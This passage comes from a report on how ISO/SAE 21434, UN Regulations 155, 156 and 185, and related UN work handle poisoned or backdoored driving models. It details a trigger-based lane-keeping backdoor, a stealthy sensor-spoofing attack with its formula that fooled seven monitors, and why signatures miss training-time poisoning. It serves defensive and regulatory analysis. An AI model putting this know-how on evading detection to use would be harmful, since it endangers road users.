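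The lower impact rating would be reasonable only for an attentive driver and a limiter that works independently of the poisoned model.

### Published assessments of learned components

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) carried out a TARA of a camera-based perception system for highly automated cars in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. In one of their threat scenarios, which is close to the invented example, an attacker uploads manipulated images to a training dataset so that the network behaves incorrectly in specific contexts. They rate the feasibility as high, citing "easy injection", and the risk as high too. Their treatment is to monitor the integrity of the dataset.

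The same assessment gives only medium feasibility to a sticker that makes the network overlook another vehicle, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. Surprisingly, it rates poisoning as easier than applying a sticker. The published table doesn't show points for time, knowledge or access, so readers can't tell what kind of attacker the team assumed. High feasibility is reasonable for poisoning an open dataset, but not necessarily a private one.

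The proposed treatment would stop only some attacks. If monitoring means checking that files haven't changed, it would miss recordings poisoned before the supplier downloaded them. Pavlitska and colleagues also list the model update and training pipeline as an asset, but set it aside because their study concerns weaknesses inherent in neural networks. A carmaker's own TARA would need to include it.

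*Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) uses a different method, DREAD, which averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Poisoning a driving model scores 3.8, an insider threat in manufacturing 3.6 and tampering with sensor data 2.8. The score for affected users suits an attack on a model that many cars share. But these scores also depend on expert judgement, and the study assesses poisoning in general instead of following one attacker step by step.

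### Suppliers, datasets and pretrained weights

In the invented example, the poisoning happens before the carmaker receives anything. Clause 7 of ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity work that a customer and supplier divide between them. When a carmaker evaluates a supplier, the supplier can provide a record of capability, which Upstream's *Supply Chain Strategies* describes as evidence of how the supplier manages vehicle and information security. A good record would reassure the carmaker about the supplier's access controls, but it wouldn't show that a particular dataset was clean.

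The carmaker and supplier also make a cybersecurity interface agreement, which sets out who does what. VDA, Germany's car industry association, has published a matrix for dividing the work, which makes both sides responsible for the agreement. Under the matrix, the supplier delivers a short version of the cybersecurity case (the argument that the remaining risks are acceptable) and keeps the full version on its premises. A carmaker that wanted to know where the training images came from might have to visit the supplier or ask for more in the agreement.

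An agreement could require the supplier to record its data sources, check a sample of labels and report suspected tampering. But the standard defines the agreement only as one about cybersecurity activities, so the companies have to decide whether those include checking training data.

How far the standard covers the dataset itself is debatable. An asset is any object that has value or contributes to value, and *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) notes that it can be data. But the standard applies to systems in the vehicle, and training data normally stays on external systems such as back-end servers. Companies may consider these systems, but they are outside the standard's scope. A team can still bring the dataset into the TARA by treating the finished model as the asset and the dataset as part of the attack path, but this depends on somebody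 on the team thinking of the dataset.

The standard's recommendation on information security doesn't cover a set of road images. It advises companies to protect work products from unauthorised changes, for example by keeping them on a secure file server, but a work product is the result of one of the standard's cybersecurity activities, such as a risk assessment. A sensible supplier would store its images just as securely anyway.

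Pretrained weights resemble what the standard calls an off-the-shelf component, such as an open-source software library. Such a component isn't made for a specific customer, and its developers need not have followed ISO/SAE 21434. A company that uses one inherits its security risks, as Packt's *Acquisition and integration of supplier components* points out, and has to deal with them in its own product.

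The match isn't perfect, because the definition requires that a company can use the component without modifying its design or implementation, and fine-tuning changes the weights. The rules on reuse may fit better, since they call for an analysis when a company plans to modify an existing component. If the original developers didn't follow the standard, the company can rely on existing documentation and a rationale. For weights from a public repository, that documentation may be little more than a short description and some accuracy figures. A supplier could formally meet these provisions without knowing anything about who trained the model.

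The standard is clearer about training software. Companies must manage any tool that can influence the cybersecurity of a component, for instance by authenticating the tool or controlling access to it. A machine-learning framework fits this description, so the supplier has a firm reason to check that the packages it installs are genuine. Until support for the product ends, companies must also keep the configuration information needed to maintain its security. If they include the versions of the dataset and pretrained weights in this information, they can identify the affected cars when somebody discovers poisoning years later.

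### An attack on lane keeping that monitors missed

The attack-potential score has no factor for how well an attack avoids detection. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), Mairaj ud din and Ahmed studied this problem with a simulated lane-keeping system. Their attacker sent false position measurements over the car's internal network while it was driving. This was not a backdoor attack, because the attacker didn't touch any training data or model.

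The attacker first records ordinary network traffic and uses it to build a simple statistical model that predicts the car's next reported position in the lane. During the attack, the attacker replaces the real measurement with

$$\tilde y_k=\hat y_k+s\,\beta\tau\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{k-k_0}{n}\right)$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the predicted position at time step $k$ and $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the direction. The attack starts at step $k_0$ and the false offset grows over $n$ steps. Its final size is a multiple $\beta$ of $\tau$, the prediction error that ordinary driving exceeds only 1% of the time. Because the offset grows slowly and otherwise follows the car's normal movement, the controller accepts it. It steers to correct an error that doesn't exist, and the real car drifts out of its lane while the reported position looks normal.

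The car moved 1.25 metres from its intended path, while the edge of the lane was only 0.9 metres from its centre. It stayed outside the lane for 9.21 of the attack's 9.6 seconds. The researchers tested seven monitors, five of them learned, and set each to give false alarms 1% of the time in normal driving. During the attack, no monitor raised an alarm more than 2.4% of the time. During four conventional attacks that also took the car out of its lane, such as sending random values or blocking the signal, the best monitor raised an alarm between 66% and 100% of the time.

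Mairaj ud din and Ahmed compared their attack with an older type in which the attacker knows the car's dynamics and the design of its controller. The two attacks moved the car equally far but received very different scores.

| Factor | Attacker with design data | Attacker with recorded traffic only |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
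| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 8 |
| Feasibility | Low | High |
| Risk value | 3 | 5 |

The four conventional attacks also got a risk value of 5, although the monitors caught them easily. To separate them from the stealthy attack, Mairaj ud din and Ahmed propose adding detection to one of the standard's example formulas:

$$R_{\text{det}}=1+I\cdot F\cdot(1-A)$$

$I$ and $F$ are numerical values for impact and feasibility, and $A$ is the alarm rate of the best monitor. The stealthy attack scores 4.91, while sending random values scores 1.01.

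The simulation covered only one manoeuvre by a 380 kg vehicle at 20 km/h, and the results are averages of three runs. The alarm setting is also unrealistic, because at 1,000 measurements a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means about ten false alarms every second. Over 9.6 seconds, a monitor would raise about 96 alarms in normal driving and up to 230 during the attack. A monitor that counted alarms over several seconds might detect the difference, although clustered alarms would make this harder.

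A more basic problem with the proposed formula is that an alarm doesn't by itself keep a car in its lane. When the attacker blocked the position signal, one monitor detected the attack immediately, yet the car still spent about a second outside the lane. The formula scores this attack 1.00, the same as an attack that never took the car out of its lane. A company should lower the risk rating only if the car can respond to the alarm in time.

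### What carries over to backdoors

A team that assumes an attacker needs confidential design data may greatly overestimate how hard an attack is. Han and colleagues poisoned lane detectors without knowing which type the developer would train, so it would be a mistake to give that kind of attack a high knowledge score for the model's design. An outsider may still struggle to find out which dataset to poison.

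The lack of a detection factor also matters for backdoors. The supplier's first tests would catch crude poisoning that ruined the lane-keeping model. A backdoor that passed every test could still get the same risk value if the attacker's effort and the possible harm were the same. The team can correct for this when it describes the attack path by treating the supplier's tests as an obstacle that stops the crude attack but not the backdoor.

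The proposed formula would be hard to apply to a backdoor. Mairaj ud din and Ahmed measured the alarm rate by running attacks they had designed themselves. A carmaker doesn't know the trigger in a poisoned model, so it can't measure how often a monitor would detect that trigger. It could plant its own backdoors in test models and measure the alarm rate, but an attacker might choose a very different trigger. Until there is good evidence that the monitor detects backdoors, it would be safer to give no discount.

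The alarm rates themselves don't apply to a backdoored model. The monitors looked for false or missing measurements on the car's network, but a backdoored model sends a genuine steering command from the component that is supposed to send it, so such monitors might well detect nothing wrong.

### The planned revision

The second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 will probably not settle whether training data is in scope. Krzeszewski (2025), who co-convenes the working group, lists its main decisions in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*. The scope and structure will stay the same, and external systems will remain out of scope, with references to other standards that cover them. AI is not among the main themes listed, but the group could still add material on it.

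Some of the planned changes could help indirectly. The group intends to add examples of TARAs, including one from a supplier's point of view, and guidance for companies that have only partial information about how others will use their component. An example involving a learned component would make teams more likely to consider poisoning. Separately, SAE groups are working on how companies exchange TARA results and on bills of materials for the supply chain. If a bill of materials listed datasets and pretrained weights, a carmaker could see whether two suppliers had started from the same model.

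Krzeszewski expected development to start in 2026 and take at least three years. Omnex (2026), a training company, gives the second quarter of 2029 as the publication date.

Two companion documents are further along. BSI, the British standards body, lists ISO/SAE TR 8477, on cybersecurity verification and validation, as published, and the working group plans to merge it into the new edition. ISO/SAE PAS 8475 covers assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility, which is how hard an attack should be once protective measures are in place. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected it in early 2026, but in October Breier and Hou described it as still going through publication. A carmaker could set a feasibility target in a supplier agreement, for example by requiring that the feasibility of poisoning the lane-keeping model be low or lower. The supplier would then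 need evidence about its data to show it had met the target.

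## UN Regulations 155 and 156: cybersecurity approval and software updates

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity approval a condition of sale in the countries that apply it. The EU has required this approval for new car types since July 2022 and for all new cars since July 2024. UN Regulation 156 sets a second condition, on software updates. Neither regulation mentions training data, and a carmaker could probably get both approvals for a car with the poisoned lane-keeping model. But Regulation 155 requires carmakers, in general terms, to assess relevant risks, and an authority could use that requirement to ask how a supplier trained its model.

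Regulation 155 applies to cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. Regulation 156 excludes motorcycles but includes farm vehicles that accept software updates, so a self-driving tractor comes under Regulation 156 but not 155.

### From certificate to annual report

The consolidated text, *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), divides approval into two stages. In the first, an approval authority audits the manufacturer's cyber security management system (CSMS), the processes it uses to find and treat risks from development until the last car is no longer in use. If the manufacturer passes, the authority issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

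The manufacturer then applies for approval of a vehicle type. It must identify the vehicle's critical elements, carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test whether the protection works. A TARA can supply much of the evidence for this, because the regulation's requirements correspond closely to those of ISO/SAE 21434, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

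The authority, or a test organisation it has appointed, checks the documents and then tests a sample of the security measures on a vehicle. The sample concentrates on risks that the manufacturer rated as high, so the manufacturer's ratings influence what the authority tests. In the TARA of the lane-keeping model, poisoning by an outsider got a risk value of 5 or 2, depending on whether the attacker knew which data the supplier used. If a team settled on 2, the authority would have little reason to investigate the poisoning risk further.

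Some measures are also much easier to test on a vehicle than others. A tester can send an extreme steering command and see whether the limiter caps it. But any checks on the training labels took place at a supplier's office months earlier, so the authority can only examine the records.

Italy's transport ministry has published its assessment method in *UN Regulation No. 155* (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, 2022). Inspectors give each item on a checklist 0, 1 or 2 points. A vehicle type needs an average of at least 1.7 with no zeros, and the repeated tests must also go well. Up to 30% of the items can score 1 if the rest score 2. A vehicle type could therefore pass with a 1 on supplier risks, but not with a 0.

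The ministry allows at most three days for the on-site assessment and two for repeating tests, which leaves little time to search for an unknown trigger. It requires its cybersecurity experts to have at least 40 hours of training on Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434, but it doesn't require any knowledge of machine learning. Outside experts normally help with the tests and might supply that knowledge.

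After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its cars for attacks and report the results to the authority at least once a year. If the authority finds the reports inadequate, it can withdraw the CSMS certificate, and the manufacturer may then lose its vehicle approvals.

The manufacturer must also provide data that helps investigators analyse an attack, but the regulation doesn't specifically require the camera images that investigators would need to spot the striped post.

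### The threats in Annex 5

Annex 5 lists threats and mitigations, and an authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer didn't consider all the threats. The annex uses the word "backdoors" only for ways into a server over the internet. None of its threats concerns training data or a trained model, but five could cover the lane-keeping model if an authority reads them broadly.

| Threat | Listed mitigation | Would it stop the poisoned model? |
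|---|---|---|
| 1.1: staff abuse their privileges on back-end servers | M1: security controls that reduce the risk of insider attack | Possibly, if a second person reviews changes to labels |
| 12.3: somebody manipulates software before an intact update process | M16: secure update procedures | Only if the procedures include checks on the model before release |
| 23.1: somebody fabricates vehicle control software | M7: access control for the vehicle's data and code | No, because the carmaker installs the model itself |
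| 25.1: somebody falsifies the settings of key functions, such as braking | M7: access control for the vehicle's data and code | No, though it could hinder changes to the weights inside a car |
| 27.1: hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | M23: cybersecurity best practices in development | Depends on what the carmaker counts as best practice |

If the carmaker delivers the poisoned model as an update, threat 12.3 describes the situation almost exactly. But its mitigation, M16, doesn't fit, because further securing an intact update process can't remove a backdoor that was already in the software. If the carmaker installs the model at the factory, there is no update for M16 to protect.

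Threat 1.1 is listed under a heading about back-end servers "related to vehicles in the field". A server that collects recordings from customers' cars clearly qualifies. It's less clear whether the heading covers an annotation company's server, which holds images for a car that isn't on sale yet. Even if it does, a dishonest annotator already has permission to edit labels, so keeping out unauthorised staff wouldn't stop them. The supplier would need to log each change and have someone else review a sample of the changes.

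Threats 23.1 and 25.1 cover interference with the car's software or settings. A network's weights are parameters in the mathematical sense, so an attack that changed them in the car's memory would arguably fall under 25.1. In the invented example, the supplier's training run produces the bad weights and the carmaker authorises them, so nobody interferes with the car.

Entry 27.1, under the heading of compromised parts or supplies, is the best match for a backdoored component because a backdoor is engineered to enable an attack. The entry applies whether the direct supplier or someone further up the chain planted it. But the corresponding mitigation, M23, doesn't specify which cybersecurity practices count. An authority could reasonably accept a carmaker that only follows secure coding rules, or one that also checks where its supplier's data and pretrained weights came from.

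Annex 5 also has an entry, threat 32.1, that comes close to describing the striped post. It includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The listed mitigation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which does not help against an object beside a public road. The entries on falsified vehicle data include a more useful mitigation, which is to compare data from different sources. An independent check on the car's position would do this.

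### Unlisted risks and suppliers

Under paragraph 7.3.3, the manufacturer must consider "any other relevant risk" as well as the listed threats. Once its assessment includes data poisoning, paragraph 7.3.4 requires it to protect the vehicle with proportionate measures. If the mitigation in Annex 5 is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must use another one. A manufacturer that had identified the risk couldn't rely only on its secure update process, and would need a measure such as label checks or an independent check on the car's position.

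Poisoning seems to be a relevant risk under the regulation, even if nobody has recorded such an attack on a production vehicle. The regulation defines a threat as a "potential cause" of an unwanted incident, so an incident need not have happened already, and Han and colleagues have shown that poisoned lane detectors can mislead real test vehicles. However, an authority can easily check an application against a published list but may not notice that an unlisted risk is missing, so a carmaker that never considered poisoning may well get approval.

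An authority can also raise the subject under the rules on suppliers. Paragraph 7.2.2.5 requires the manufacturer to show how its CSMS manages dependencies on "contracted suppliers" and service providers. This covers the company that built the lane-keeping model, but it doesn't obviously cover the public repository from which that company downloaded its pretrained weights, since there may be no contract with the repository. Paragraph 7.3.2 is broader and requires the manufacturer to identify and manage supplier-related risks for each vehicle type. To do this for the pretrained weights, the manufacturer first has to find out that its supplier used them.

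If details of how a sealed camera unit was made are a trade secret, the manufacturer or supplier must still give the authority, in confidence, enough information to carry out its checks. The authority must refuse approval if it doesn't receive enough information to assess the vehicle's cybersecurity. It could therefore ask for a list of the datasets and pretrained weights used to build the camera's model, although the regulation doesn't mention such a list.

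### What signatures and hashes prove

Regulation 156 works similarly to Regulation 155. The original text, published in Spanish as *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea, 2021), requires the manufacturer to hold a certificate for its software update management system. The authority then tests a sample of the documented measures on a vehicle. The regulation's definition of software covers data as well as instructions, so a neural network's weights count as software.

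The manufacturer must protect the authenticity and integrity of updates and guard against manipulation before the update process begins. It must also keep "integrity validation data" for its software versions, such as checksums or hashes. A simple checksum detects accidental errors well, but an attacker can construct a different file with the same checksum. This is much harder to do with a cryptographic hash. The chance that a randomly altered file matches a 256-bit hash is about 1 in $10^{77}$.

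A hash doesn't show who released a file, because an attacker who replaces the file may be able to replace the published hash too. Manufacturers can therefore sign the hash with a secret key. The car checks the signature with a matching public key, which can be shared openly because it can't be used to produce new signatures. As long as the secret key stays secret, a valid signature shows that the key's holder approved exactly this file.

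None of these calculations involves the training data. Suppose a supplier unknowingly trains a model on a poisoned dataset $D^*$, starting from pretrained weights $\theta_0$. The carmaker hashes the resulting weights $\theta^*$ and signs the hash with its secret key $k$:

$$\theta^*=\text{Train}(D^*,\theta_0),\qquad \sigma=\text{Sign}_k\big(H(\theta^*)\big)$$

The car receives $\theta^*$ and the signature $\sigma$, recomputes the hash $H(\theta^*)$ and verifies the signature. It would accept a model trained on clean data in the same way. The signature guarantees that the car has the model the carmaker signed, including any backdoor the carmaker failed to notice.

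A supplier can detect more changes by hashing earlier, starting with the dataset and the pretrained weights. Each hash would reveal changes made after it, but not earlier poisoning.

| Tampering | Does the signature on the finished model reveal it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator changes labels before delivering the dataset | No | Comparing the labels with independent evidence |
| An intruder changes labels on the supplier's server after delivery | No | Comparing the dataset with a hash made on delivery |
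| Somebody replaces pretrained weights in a repository | No | Comparing the file with the original developer's hash |
| The original developer plants a backdoor in the pretrained weights | No | Tests designed to find backdoors, with no guarantee |
| Compromised training software alters the weights | No | Repeating the training with clean software, if it gives identical results |
| An attacker swaps the model during an update | Yes | No other check needed |
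| An attacker flips bits in the car's memory after installation | No | Hashing the weights again while the car is in use |

Even the easy checks depend on developers publishing hashes and users comparing them. *BadNets* found that this didn't always happen in the repository it examined. Repeating a training run is harder to use as a check, because small numerical differences between runs on parallel hardware can produce different weights even without tampering.

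Regulation 156 also requires the manufacturer to confirm that each update has passed verification and validation. An authority could ask whether this included a search for backdoors, but ordinary performance tests would satisfy the wording. The manufacturer must also assess whether an update adds or changes functions, and whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle. Suppose the carmaker retrains its lane-keeping model on fleet recordings, some of which show an attacker swerving past a post. The new model does slightly better in ordinary tests, so the engineers record in good faith that the update adds no new function.

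Regulation 156 is more useful once somebody has discovered a backdoor. It requires the manufacturer to track its software versions and be able to identify the vehicles that need an update, so the manufacturer could find the cars with the poisoned model and send them a replacement. Reverting to an earlier version might not help, because the supplier may have trained that version from the same pretrained weights.

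### Guidance and amendments up to 2026

WP.29, the UN forum responsible for both regulations, publishes interpretation documents that help authorities apply them. It endorsed the original guidance in November 2020, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Interpretation Documents for UN Regulation No. 155* (2021), before Han and colleagues published their attack on lane detection. An amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) explains when one country's authority can recognise a CSMS certificate from another. A further proposal, from May 2026, would add guidance on vehicles modified after approval, but neither change concerns AI.

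GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises proposals made up to May 2026 to amend Regulation 155 itself. None of the summaries mentions AI or training data, but one proposal could affect suppliers of learned components. The UK has presented a concept for approving some components separately from the vehicle, and a working group is developing it. The maker of an approved component would need its own CSMS, so an authority could directly question the company that trained the model. But carmakers might then rely on the certificate and ask fewer questions themselves. Japan has asked whether the concept includes control units that are part of the original vehicle, so it may not apply to a camera unit fitted at the factory.

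The UK also wants to add risks from companies that operate automated vehicles to Annex 5. It points out that Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers, but operators are customers. WP.29 improved the annex's examples of spoofing threats in a 2024 supplement listed by GlobalAutoRegs. A similar amendment could add poisoned training data and a matching mitigation, but WP.29 has instead taken up AI risks in separate work on automated driving.

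Practice can also change without an amendment to the text. An authority that updates its assessment methods must upload them to a shared database, where other authorities can comment. If one authority started asking for records of training data, the others would learn of it, and a disagreement could lead WP.29's working party to agree on a common interpretation that all of them must follow.

The main recent change to Regulation 156 concerns the identification numbers for software that affects a vehicle's approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). The change took effect on 4 June 2026, according to The Art of Service, which sells compliance material. WP.29 had draft guidance on the change for its June session. The guidance covers security measures and refers to ISO 24089, a standard on software updates, but GlobalAutoRegs' summary doesn't mention trained models.

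### China's cybersecurity standard

China doesn't apply Regulation 155. Its own mandatory standard, GB 44495-2024, took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026 and also requires a cybersecurity management system. The main difference is that the Chinese standard specifies technical requirements and test methods for a car's external connections, communications, software updates and stored data, whereas Regulation 155 lets manufacturers choose measures that suit their risk assessment.

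Detailed tests make it harder for a carmaker with weak protection to pass on good paperwork. They would probably do little to stop the striped post attack, because they check whether an outsider can get into the car or tamper with its software and data, and the attack requires neither.

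## UN Regulation 185 and the UN catalogue of AI risks in vehicles

UN Regulations 155 and 156 apply whether a person or a computer is driving. UN Regulation 185 adds safety rules for automated driving systems (ADS). An ADS that swerved out of its lane at a striped post would break those rules whatever the cause, but if the cause was a backdoor, the manufacturer could easily get approval before anybody knew about it. A separate UN working group lists data poisoning among the risks of using AI in vehicles. Its list has no legal force, and governments and carmakers disagree about how far binding rules should go.

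### When and where the rules apply

Regulation 185 is due to enter into force on 30 January 2027, after the objection period set out by the United Nations, unless at least 13 of the 62 parties object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported after WP.29's vote in June 2026 that this would happen in roughly a month. A country that objects doesn't have to apply the regulation even if it enters into force, and a country that agrees with it can still choose not to apply it from the start.

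The parties to the 1998 agreement established the parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26), by consensus on 24 June, with China, the EU, Japan and the United States among those in favour and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GTR 26 doesn't bind carmakers directly. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each party should start the process of bringing some or all of the text into its national rules, or give written reasons if it can't.

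According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's own mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's delegate said the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detail.

Both UN texts cover fully driverless systems and systems that let a person look away but expect that person to take over when asked. They do not cover ordinary lane-keeping assistance (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The lane-keeping model in the invented example would therefore come under Regulation 185 only if the carmaker built it into an ADS. If that ADS let the driver read a book on the motorway, the driver would be unlikely to correct a sudden swerve in time.

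### What a manufacturer has to show

The ADS rules rely more on the manufacturer's processes, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests. Japan's delegate described them this way to WP.29 in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that keep the ADS safe throughout its life. An authority audits this management system. The manufacturer also writes a safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads.

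The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, quotes two of the main requirements from the draft GTR. The ADS must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", and its driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". A competent driver who sees a striped post beside the road keeps going. A car that instead swerved into oncoming traffic would fail both requirements, whether the cause was sabotage or bad labelling. ISO 21448, by contrast, excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope.

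The difficulty is getting evidence of the backdoor before approval.

| Part of the process | Would it expose the poisoned model? |
|---|---|
| Audit of the safety management system | Only if the auditors ask how the company and its suppliers check their data |
| Simulation | Only if the simulator shows a similar post realistically enough |
| Track tests | Only if somebody puts up a similar post |
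| Tests on public roads | Only if the route passes a similar post |
| Review of the safety case | Possibly, if the assessor asks why the training data is trustworthy |
| Monitoring after sale | Possibly, but only after cars have swerved |

Authorities audit the manufacturer's list of driving scenarios to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. A roadside post is foreseeable, but an engineer would struggle to foresee that this kind of post, out of thousands of ordinary objects, makes the car steer out of its lane.

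Whether a manufacturer detects a backdoor also depends on how it interprets the human-driver benchmark. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows several approaches, including comparisons with data on a population of drivers and with specific expected behaviour. A backdoored ADS could have a lower crash rate than human drivers in every test and still drive dangerously near one particular post. A comparison of behaviour could reveal the problem, but only if the manufacturer tested that scene.

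The rules on simulation are unusually detailed, and the Alliance complains that they extend to the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation tools. An amendment from June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, also requires manufacturers to document the purpose of each set of simulation tools and identify its limits. An assessor could use this to ask which roadside objects the simulator can show. A manufacturer might still keep poorer records of who labelled the training images than of who ran the simulator.

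Under the same amendment, manufacturers describe how the ADS responds to failures, for instance by using a backup, relying on diverse systems or switching off an automated function. Diverse systems could help against a backdoor if the second system was trained on different data and built from different pretrained weights. A backup that waits for the main system to report a fault would not help, because the poisoned model would report normal operation.

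Authorities may also find parts of the regulation hard to apply. In September 2026 the UK identified requirements in Regulation 185 with no specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Monitoring after sale

Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in use and report significant safety events. The draft GTR's thresholds included an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance considers both too broad and gives the example of somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Thresholds like these could be too narrow for detecting a backdoor. A car that swerved at the post and returned to its lane without hitting anything might meet neither, although several such swerves in one place would be a valuable clue.

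The European Commission has studied measurements that might warn of danger before anyone is hurt, using data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Neither would necessarily reveal a car leaving its lane on an empty road. The distance to the lane markings would be more useful there, if something other than the poisoned model measured it.

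Vehicles must also carry a data storage system for automated driving. The draft guidance discusses records of when someone switched the automated driving system (ADS) on or off. Those records would show that the ADS was driving when the car crashed, but not that there was a post beside the road.

### AI, training data and security in the text

Training data isn't a main subject of either text. NHTSA lists six parts of the draft GTR: general requirements, interaction with users, the manufacturer's duties, the testing environment, the safety case and monitoring after sale. The guidance document covers the same subjects and places an explanation next to each requirement. It adds no obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so a paragraph about poisoned data in the guidance would only help authorities interpret the existing requirements.

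The drafters did discuss AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a December 2025 paper from OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and parts suppliers, on clarifying the draft GTR's statement on the use of AI. Three months earlier, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) had a more specific paper on its agenda, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025) lists as "Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems". GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the 2026 draft guidance does not include datasets among its topics, so the proposal seems to have had little effect on the draft so far.

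One likely reason is that the GTR's drafters wanted rules that are "performance based and technology neutral", a phrase the Alliance quotes. A rule about training data would apply only to systems that learn from data. But nearly every ADS now has learned components, so keeping the rules neutral leaves out a problem that most manufacturers share.

Inside Global Tech notes that an ADS must have cybersecurity and software update capabilities. Where Regulation 155 applies, the carmaker also needs cybersecurity approval. The United States doesn't apply Regulation 155, and the Alliance has asked NHTSA to explain how the GTR would fit with a proposed US cybersecurity standard. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases, testing and fleet maintenance, but none specifically about cybersecurity or training data.

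### The UN working group and its list of risks

In March 2025 the UK, also speaking for Germany, proposed a WP.29 working group on AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the suggested tasks: review the literature, write guidance on best practice, report back, and then consider whether more work was needed. The EU's delegate stressed that the results should not prejudge whether countries needed to go further, for example by drafting binding requirements. WP.29 agreed to create the group and adopted its terms of reference that June. The UK, Japan and the United States co-chair the group.

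The group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicle safety systems, with a catalogue of risks. The version of 24 April 2026 lists 23 risks, grouped by five stages in the life of an AI system: specification, model design and training, data, testing, and operation. The risks include data poisoning, insufficient test coverage, and distribution shift, which happens when driving conditions differ from those in the model's training data.

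For each risk, the catalogue refers readers to relevant parts of ISO/PAS 8800, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the EU AI Act and other documents, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The quality of its advice on poisoning therefore depends on those documents. A supplier who follows the catalogue to ISO/PAS 8800 for help with data poisoning, for example, could find mostly advice on preventing accidental errors.

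By late August the group was also drawing on Regulations 155 and 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation 155 deals with deliberate attacks.

OICA and CLEPA proposed a catalogue with 14 risks across the same five stages. They may have combined some of the other risks rather than ignored them. In June they asked the group to merge several risks and to delete, merge and restructure parts of the table of recommended practices, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A shorter list is easier to use, but if an editor merged data poisoning into a general entry on data quality, safety engineers might well think only of accidental errors.

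The UK wanted to add six organisational risks. One was inadequate management of the AI supply chain, which fits the invented example because neither the carmaker nor its supplier knows who trained the downloaded weights. Another was having the same people develop and verify a model, since they may test it on data from the same poisoned source. A third was a lack of control over changes to AI-related material, which means an annotator can alter labels unnoticed.

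The consolidated draft of 12 May 2026 kept data poisoning as a risk. It also added a category for risks to the whole system, such as poor documentation and governance, where the UK's supply-chain risk would fit naturally. For each risk, the draft gives example practices for manufacturers, suppliers and approval authorities.

The document was still unfinished in June, so WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group discussed a proposal in July to move the table of practices to an annex and replace it in the main text with a discussion of common themes.

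The catalogue is not binding, so an authority couldn't refuse a vehicle just because its manufacturer had ignored it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an informal working group can develop proposals for WP.29 without following the UN's formal rules of procedure, but only WP.29 can act on them.

The catalogue could still influence approvals under Regulation 155, because manufacturers must also consider relevant risks that the regulation doesn't list. A carmaker would find it harder to argue that poisoning is irrelevant once a WP.29 group has listed it as a risk for vehicles.

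### The dispute over binding rules

The European Commission has been the most openly dissatisfied with a guidance-only approach. When the group proposed revised terms of reference in March 2026, the Commission's delegate questioned whether they would still meet the needs of several countries, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Revisions on Terms of Reference of IWG on AI* (2026). Canada, France, Sweden, the UK and the United States supported the revision, and WP.29 adopted it.

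Sweden's delegate added that authorities and test organisations will eventually need to know how to assess AI. Italy's assessors for Regulation 155, for instance, currently don't need to know anything about machine learning. The April draft of the reference document also said that existing regulations may need evaluation to deal with testing and updating AI.

In a February 2026 letter about the GTR as a whole, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports adopting it but objects to regulating companies' internal processes. It argues that process rules don't set a minimum level of safety and depend heavily on individual judgement, and that outside reviewers don't remove this subjectivity. It also worries that the GTR could expose confidential business information. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and measurable, so that manufacturers can certify their own vehicles.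 A rule that a model must contain no backdoor would not meet this requirement, because nobody can measure whether a large network is free of backdoors.

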